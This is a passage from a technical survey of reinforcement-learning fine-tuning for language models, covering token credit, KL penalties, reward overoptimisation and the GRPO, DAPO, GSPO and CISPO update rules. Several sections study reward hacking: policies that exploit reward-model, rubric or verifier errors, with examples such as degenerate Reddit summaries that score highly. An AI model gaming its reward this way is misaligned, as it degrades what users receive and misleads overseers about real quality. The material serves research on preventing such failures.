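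When the relevance scores are nearly equal, standardising can turn small random differences into a full-sized signal, because it divides them by a tiny standard deviation. If the scores are exactly equal, every difference from the mean is zero. Missing content is also a risk, since no token in the answer is responsible for it.

Across three models, the method beat the best ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 2.5 points on the share of prompts with every requirement met, and by 1.6 points on the share of individual requirements met. The discriminator added 8.5% to the compute. In a control experiment, the Qwen3 model scored 83.0% on IFEval when all tokens had the same weight. The discriminator raised this to 85.2%, but random token weights had a much larger effect, lowering it to 70.4%. Performance also fell when the token scores had more than half the weight of the whole-answer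 advantage.

### Reward models as value functions

A reward model outputs a number at every token, but standard training uses only the last one. The earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score from the text so far:

$$V_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_k \,\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, a prediction of the expected final score is called a value function. The training needs no labels for individual steps and adds two terms to the usual comparison loss. One penalises the squared difference between each intermediate output and the final score, and the other penalises the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. The average of the possible results minimises the expected squared error, so both terms push the output towards the expected final score.

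The change $V_k - V_{k-1}$ estimates how much token $k$ improved or harmed the answer. In one example the model lists the Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs. The predicted score drops sharply at the error and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. These changes also avoid the problem of summed step scores, because neighbouring terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_K - V_0$$

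The total depends only on the final score and the starting prediction, however many steps lie between them.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method picked the better of two answers 88.9% of the time from their first halves alone, compared with 60.1% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. The benefit was much smaller for small models. A competing method, which derives token scores from a ratio of probabilities like the implicit reward in DPO, reached 78.3% on the first halves but only 82.6% on complete answers.

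Finding the exact step where a mathematical argument goes wrong is harder. On ProcessBench, which tests this, an 8-billion-parameter version of Nikulkov's model scored 44.9, slightly ahead of other models trained only on final results. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The models differ in size as well as training data, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the labels, but it suggests that final results alone are a weak source of step scores.

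The saving in compute is better established. PPO's usual separate value network takes 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Nikulkov used one frozen network as both reward model and value function, which reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar scores on the validation prompts. Another variant trained a small add-on for the value function. A judge model rated the resulting policy equal to the standard one, preferring each about a third of the time.

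### A teacher that scores every token

If a stronger model is available, it can supply the token scores. In on-policy distillation, which developers took up widely in 2025 and 2026, the policy, or student, writes the text and the stronger model, or teacher, computes the probability it would have given to each token. The score is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

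If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the score is −3.9. The average score over the student's possible choices is minus the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's at that point, so training makes the student choose tokens as the teacher would.

In ordinary distillation, the student imitates texts the teacher wrote, so it is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues described this problem, called exposure bias, in 2015. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text and still gives feedback on every token. A 2,000-token answer receives 2,000 scores, where a verifier would give one. The teacher can compute them all in a single pass without generating any text, and it needs no reference answer. Developers can also use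 a different teacher for each type of prompt to combine specialist models into one.

Each token usually receives credit only for its own score, as in the 2020 proposal to mark individual tokens. Adding the scores of later tokens would create a new version of the length problem. The average score at each position is zero or negative, so a student could raise its expected total score by stopping early.

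The method's main limit is the teacher. Its scores measure agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right, so they don't directly reward surpassing it. They may also be unreliable after a passage the teacher would never have written. The two models also need matching vocabularies, or some way to translate between them, because the method compares them token by token.

### When one final reward is enough

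A single final reward is safer when a program can check the result, the policy already succeeds on some rollouts, and no reliable scorer exists for the intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning developed under this kind of reward. Giving every token equal credit for the result is crude, but the errors average out over many rollouts because a token that contributes nothing appears in both good and bad answers. A step scorer's systematic errors do not average out, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

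Finer credit becomes more attractive as rollouts get longer, because each one takes more compute and a single result gives less information about any particular step. It also suits answers with many separate requirements, where different failures can produce the same total score. The final reward should still usually keep most of the weight, as it did in the best setting of *Rubrics to Tokens*. Before relying on token scores, a developer can run that paper's two controls, one with equal weights for all tokens and one with random weights.

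## Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point

A reward becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs drift from the texts that raters compared or that the reward's designers tested, and training favours texts that the reward scores too highly. Developers therefore often limit how far the policy can move from the reference model.

The limit also helps keep the output varied, because maximising expected reward alone favours a single answer to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A model that always produces the same text is a poor text generator, and its probabilities no longer show how uncertain it is.

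### Reward minus a price on drift

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected reward:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β is a price on drift. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit into one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

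The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the formula DPO starts from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with a sequence of steps in place of a single answer.

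Training software uses the rollouts to estimate the divergence between the current model and the starting model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, implementations usually apply a penalty to each token, based on the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and add the reward model's score at the end.

### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β at 0.5, multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546. Dividing by their total of 2.111 gives probabilities of about 43%, 32% and 26%. With β at 0.2, the third answer's probability is 94%.

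Now suppose that the reward model has overrated the third answer, which people would score −1 instead of 2. The last column of the table gives the average quality by the correct scores:

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL divergence | Average measured reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
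| β = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 4.22 | 1.94 | −0.88 |

Measured reward rises with each row of the table, while quality first improves and then collapses. Under a strong penalty, the second answer, whose score is correct, raises the policy's quality more than the third lowers it. Under a weak penalty, the policy mostly produces the third answer.

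The third answer starts out 90 times less likely than the first, so it needs a reward advantage of more than β log 90, or about 4.5β, to become the more likely of the two. Its advantage is 2, which is enough when β is 0.2 but not when β is 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β copied from another project is of little use unless the rewards have the same scale.

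### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the third answer against the first are 1 to 90. With $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence favours the third answer by a factor of $e^4 \approx 54.6$, so the posterior odds are 54.6 to 90. The reward is weak evidence when β is large and becomes nearly conclusive as β shrinks.

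Korbak and colleagues argue that this view explains the penalty better than reinforcement learning does. It separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, so a developer can ask which of the two has failed. The target also need not come from a numerical reward. To stop a model from swearing, a developer can set the probability of every text containing a swear word to zero and scale up the rest proportionally. A developer can also aim for the same target without changing any weights, by discarding unacceptable samples at generation time.

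They also note that related methods can match a target distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. But they acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. It also describes only the optimum, and real runs usually stop well before they reach it.

### How quality falls while measured reward rises

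OpenAI's summarisation project was an early study that measured overoptimisation using human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Their reward included a KL penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen.

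"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) tested how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model by training a series of policies with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

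The most heavily optimised policy shown had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point. Spread over 48 tokens, the intended maximum length, that would make a typical token about 180 times more likely than under the original model. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed the same formula, with "stubbornly", three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and an obscene plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, which may be part of why the reward model scored them highly.

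Human labels are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

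$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak gold score at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n sampling and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy reward model left $a$ about the same but lowered $b$. If $a$ were 1, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raise the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

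Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiments also showed that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is not safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

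Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same RL curve to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Overoptimisation with current reward models and rubrics

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much divergence a given number of comparisons can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest training set contained 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, a policy can improve average quality by no more than roughly

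$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small $K$ prevents the policy from using what the comparisons reveal, and a $K$ well above $\log(pM)$ lets it chase errors in the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Increasing $pM$ from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the ceiling from 3.7σ to 4.3σ.

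The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of probabilities rather than reinforcement learning. Divergence grows at a different rate in reinforcement learning, so developers can rely on the logarithmic trend more safely than on any particular limit.

Rubrics produce the same pattern. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the trusted score on prompts unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the score from the training reward kept rising to 72%. In science, the trusted score fell by 22 points from its peak. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the policy never optimises exactly the same criteria for long. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training.

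A difference between two scores can come from the judge or from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the judge's errors by giving the same rubric to three stronger models and crediting a criterion only when all three agree that it is met. This method does not detect gaps in the rubric itself.

### Why a small divergence may not protect quality

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) emphasises that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. A divergence of 0.92, as at a β of 0.5 in the three-answer example, is enough to raise a flaw's frequency from 1% to about 34% if all of the divergence comes from producing that flaw more often. If the flaw starts at one in ten thousand, the same divergence can still raise it to about 14%. The divergence needed depends on the logarithm of the original probability, so even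 very rare behaviour takes fairly little divergence to reach.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$ as $t$ grows. Financial returns are a standard example.

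Suppose the chance that a text from the reference model has a measured reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. A new policy gives such texts a total probability of $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference. These texts alone then contribute at least 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of $t$. The KL divergence is about

$$\frac{10}{t} \log \frac{10/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{10}{t} \log\left(10\,t^2\right).$$

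The divergence is about 0.16 at a $t$ of 1,000 and 0.0003 at a million. The policy's measured reward increases greatly with almost no divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, average quality stays close to where it began. No setting of β rules out such policies. In the earlier formula, $Z$ is infinite, so the objective has no maximum.

With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the same manoeuvre has a divergence of about 10 however large $t$ becomes, so the penalty still limits it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty makes average quality grow without bound.

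The weak assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of the text's quality. A reward model might score excellent and terrible texts exactly but make large random errors on average ones. Even though these errors cancel out overall, the highest scores would go to average texts that it overrates, so selecting for high scores would not produce excellent texts. Kwa's team think that some dependence of this kind explains why quality fell in Gao's experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause a fall.

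They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none useful for exploiting a heavy tail. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and a training run might not find them.

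A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, removes the heavy-tail problem, but it does not remove ordinary errors and can create new ones. For example, if a trading agent's reward is capped, very large losses are penalised no more than losses at the cap, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

### Ways to set the limit

A fixed β is the simplest choice, but the resulting divergence depends on the scale of the rewards and the length of the run. Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This makes runs easier to compare, though someone still has to choose the target. Kwa and colleagues warn that a policy at its divergence limit can keep raising the reward by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its ordinary outputs declines.

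In early stopping, the developer saves checkpoints and keeps the one that scores best on a measure not used in the reward. This needs no reference model in the training loss, and Gao's results suggest that it may protect quality as well as a penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, early stopping on such a measure would have ended the medical run near step 240, although there was no reason to stop based on the training reward.

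Resetting replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds are equivalent to a single round at $\beta/k$, because each one multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With β = 1, the third answer in the example would reach 6% after one round, 26% after two and 94% after five. Resets therefore slow drift without limiting its total. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because a strongly penalised policy can still reach the highest reward, but this is an advantage only if the reward is right.

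In practice, resetting the reference differs from using a smaller β. In summarisation experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting gave better gold scores than either using a lower β from the start or gradually lowering β to match each round's theoretical optimum. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy in a region where the reward model has worked well so far. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with a reference that follows a moving average of the policy's weights.

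Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons addresses the cause of the problem. Stiennon's team alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining the reward model on all of them. Fresh comparisons can cover the strange texts that the current policy generates. They could therefore be more useful than the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues implies, because that law assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose the pairs. Fresh comparisons do not always help, however, as Gwern found with music. Another approach, which needs no new judgments, is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this approach, which cannot detect an error that all the models share.

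For a learned reward, a reasonable plan combines a moderate penalty, a trusted measure for choosing the checkpoint, and new judgments before any reset. Without new judgments, a reset lets the policy move further from the texts on which the reward model is reliable.

### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty. They argued that a model learning to reason at length can diverge far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Their reward was a rule-based check of the final answer, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the model could exploit. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and compute that a reference model uses.

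A penalty can hold back progress, especially on hard problems. With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula for sharpening under majority voting also gives the best policy's success rate, with the reference model's success rate as the starting probability. At a β of 0.2, the success rate rises to 99% on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but to only 13% on one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the success rate on the harder problem to 96%.

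*DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to score 50% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO in the same project. The paper attributes the gain to five other changes and does not test the removal of the penalty separately, so the result shows only that a run can do well without the penalty. Other projects nevertheless adopted its removal, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs.

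Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA objected in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) that the argument applies mainly to base models. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently. Without a penalty, its entropy dropped sharply early in training. A penalty with a β of only 0.0001 slowed this drop, as did a looser clipping limit on updates that raise a token's probability. The final recipe used both.

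A penalty this small hardly restricts which answers the model can come to favour. Even a text whose log-probability in the reference model is 1,000 below another's would need a reward advantage of only about 0.1 to become equally likely. The penalty could still preserve variety, because at the optimum two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however small β is. Without a penalty, any division of probability between two correct answers earns the same expected reward, and chance differences in sampling can eliminate one of them. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts also keeps its ratio to the correct answers, so a penalty can help keep it rare relative to them if it was rare in the reference model.

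Liu and colleagues also found that extending their first run caused a sudden drop in performance on programming problems. They reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell, and training improved again. After about 16,000 GPU-hours, the model had gained 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Several resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of rollouts, so the experiment does not show how much resetting the reference model contributed.

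By 2026 there was no single rule for whether, or how strongly, to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checks answers exactly and by default uses the *DAPO* objective, with no KL penalty. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a KL-regularised objective for rubrics, where a judge may favour long or flattering answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which trains one model on several kinds of task at once, varies the strength of the penalty by domain and finds that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

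Developers who keep the penalty also have to estimate it correctly. A common formula, called K3, uses the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for each sampled token:

$$k_3 = \rho - \log \rho - 1$$

K3 gives the right divergence when averaged over the policy's own tokens, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that differentiating it inside the loss gives the wrong gradient. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, the ratio is 100, and K3 pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 99 instead of the correct log 100, or 4.6. A few rare tokens can therefore dominate an update and destabilise the run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the importance ratio before differentiating, which restores the correct weight and also corrects for rollouts from an older policy.

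## Choosing the update rule and keeping the outputs varied

A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over a whole run. Developers usually take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, so each batch also needs its own limit. Most update rules take this limit from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017.

### From rollouts to new weights

One round of PPO has four steps:

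1. The current policy generates a batch of rollouts. The software records the probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that this policy gave to each token.
2. The reward source scores the rollouts, and the software converts the scores into an advantage $A_t$ for each token.
3. The software divides the batch into mini-batches. For every token in the first one, it computes the importance ratio $w_t = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, and then it takes a gradient step.
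4. It does the same with the other mini-batches, discards the rollouts and starts the next round with the new policy.

Each gradient step tries to raise the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end, and ε is usually 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. For a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.1, both terms are 1.1, and the gradient pushes the token's probability up further. At a ratio of 1.3, the smaller term is fixed at 1.2, so the token has no gradient. A token with an advantage of −1 loses its gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8. If its ratio has instead risen to 1.3, the minimum keeps the gradient that pushes its probability back down.

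Every probability ratio is 1 in the first mini-batch, so clipping can only take effect from the second step. *DAPO* took 16 steps on each batch of 8,192 rollouts. Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far a token's probability can move, because updates for other tokens can still change it.

### A value network or a group of answers

PPO estimates advantages with a value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose the network predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer, which then earns 0. The three tokens change the expected reward by +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. Each token's advantage is its own change plus the later changes, discounted by a factor λ for each token of distance.

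With λ at 0, the advantages are the changes themselves, and the second token's is the most negative. With λ at 1, they are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.2, the final reward minus each prediction. A low λ locates the mistake better if the value network is accurate, while a high λ relies more on the actual result and gives noisier estimates.

The value network takes up a lot of memory, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, add that reliable predictions are hard to get, especially for long answers. GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the network and compares several answers to the same prompt:

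$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, and the clipping works as in PPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of eight gives these values:

| Right answers | Right, divided by spread | Wrong, divided by spread | Right, undivided | Wrong, undivided |
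|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In the first row, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the right answer gets 0.875/0.331. The group in the last row provides no training signal, and such groups become more common as the policy improves.

### Two biases in the GRPO loss

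*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two biases in this procedure. One comes from dividing by the spread, which raises the relative weight of very hard and very easy prompts. In the table, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 5.3 for the prompt with one right answer and 8 for the prompt with four. Without the division, they sum to 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the hard prompt's weight from 44% to 66% of the other prompt's.

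The other bias arises because GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so a token's weight is its advantage divided by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 in one of 10,000. Where the policy can either stop with the shorter wrong answer or continue towards the longer one, training discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing. Among right answers, training favours short ones because their tokens get larger positive weights.

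This bias matters because many researchers had read growing answers as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu's team removed both divisions, using a constant in place of the answer's length, and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Answers still lengthened as the reward rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

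The team also checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found the length division in all of them, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every context has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently supports the explanation with experiments in which fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

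### What DAPO, GSPO and CISPO change

DAPO keeps the division by the spread but changes several other parts of GRPO. The project added its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in a group | 42 |
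| Replacing prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to help rare tokens, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Under the old limit (ε = 0.2), a good token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The change makes a small difference in one round, but after ten rounds at the limit, the rare token would reach 0.06 under the old rule and 0.12 under the new one.

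Equal token weights remove the length bias among answers to the same prompt. They added only one point, but *DAPO* reports that they made training more stable. The last change, dynamic sampling, keeps generating answers until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong ones. It brought the largest gain, although the order of the additions may have affected how much each contributed.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes the importance ratio itself. Zheng and colleagues argue that importance weights correct a distribution only when averaged over many samples from it. GRPO has a single sample from each next-token distribution, so its weights mostly add noise, and the noise builds up over long answers. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer $y$:

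$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The update rule uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. The team clipped this mean at 0.9997 and 1.0004. A good answer of 1,000 tokens therefore stops contributing to the gradient once it is about 1.5 times as likely as when the policy wrote it. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the limit is about 55 times.

The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one gradient step changed about 10% of the experts that the same text activated, so the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO converged normally on this model only when the software stored and reused the old choice of experts. GSPO did not need this workaround and reached higher accuracy for the same compute, even though it excluded about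 a hundred times as many tokens from the gradient.

The benefit in these results seems to come from accepting or rejecting whole answers rather than from the new ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with GSPO's clipping but without its importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to avoid clipping single tokens in these models. Stronger clipping went with a faster-growing mismatch between the generation and training software, which GSPO did not show. However, *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using one ratio per answer makes credit for individual tokens less precise, and that tight clipping limits can slow learning.

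CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps the token ratios but stops discarding tokens. It caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\min(w_t, w_{\max})\; A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The next table gives the weight on a token's gradient under each rule, with an illustrative cap of 2 for CISPO:

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO |
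|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −2 |

A good token that quickly becomes three times as likely stops contributing to the gradient in GRPO and DAPO but still contributes in CISPO. The last row shows that PPO's clipping puts no upper limit on the weight of a bad token that has become more likely, while CISPO does limit it.

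All three rules share a weakness that *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes for PPO's clipping. Among good tokens that keep their gradient, those that have gained probability get more weight than those that have lost it (for example, 1.25 versus 0.5 under DAPO). The tokens with more weight then gain more probability, which increases their weight again at the next step.

MiniMax still used CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026) used it as a standard baseline.

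### Which choices matter in large comparisons

Differences of a few points in short runs may not last. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing such choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

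$C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The run has made half its total gain when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper.

When the team changed one thing at a time in a basic recipe, GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Weighting prompts equally in the loss worked better than weighting answers or tokens equally. Dividing advantages by the spread of the group or of the whole batch gave about the same results as not dividing them. The first bias that Liu's team identified therefore seems to have little effect on final accuracy when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, though it can still distort rewards that combine several terms.

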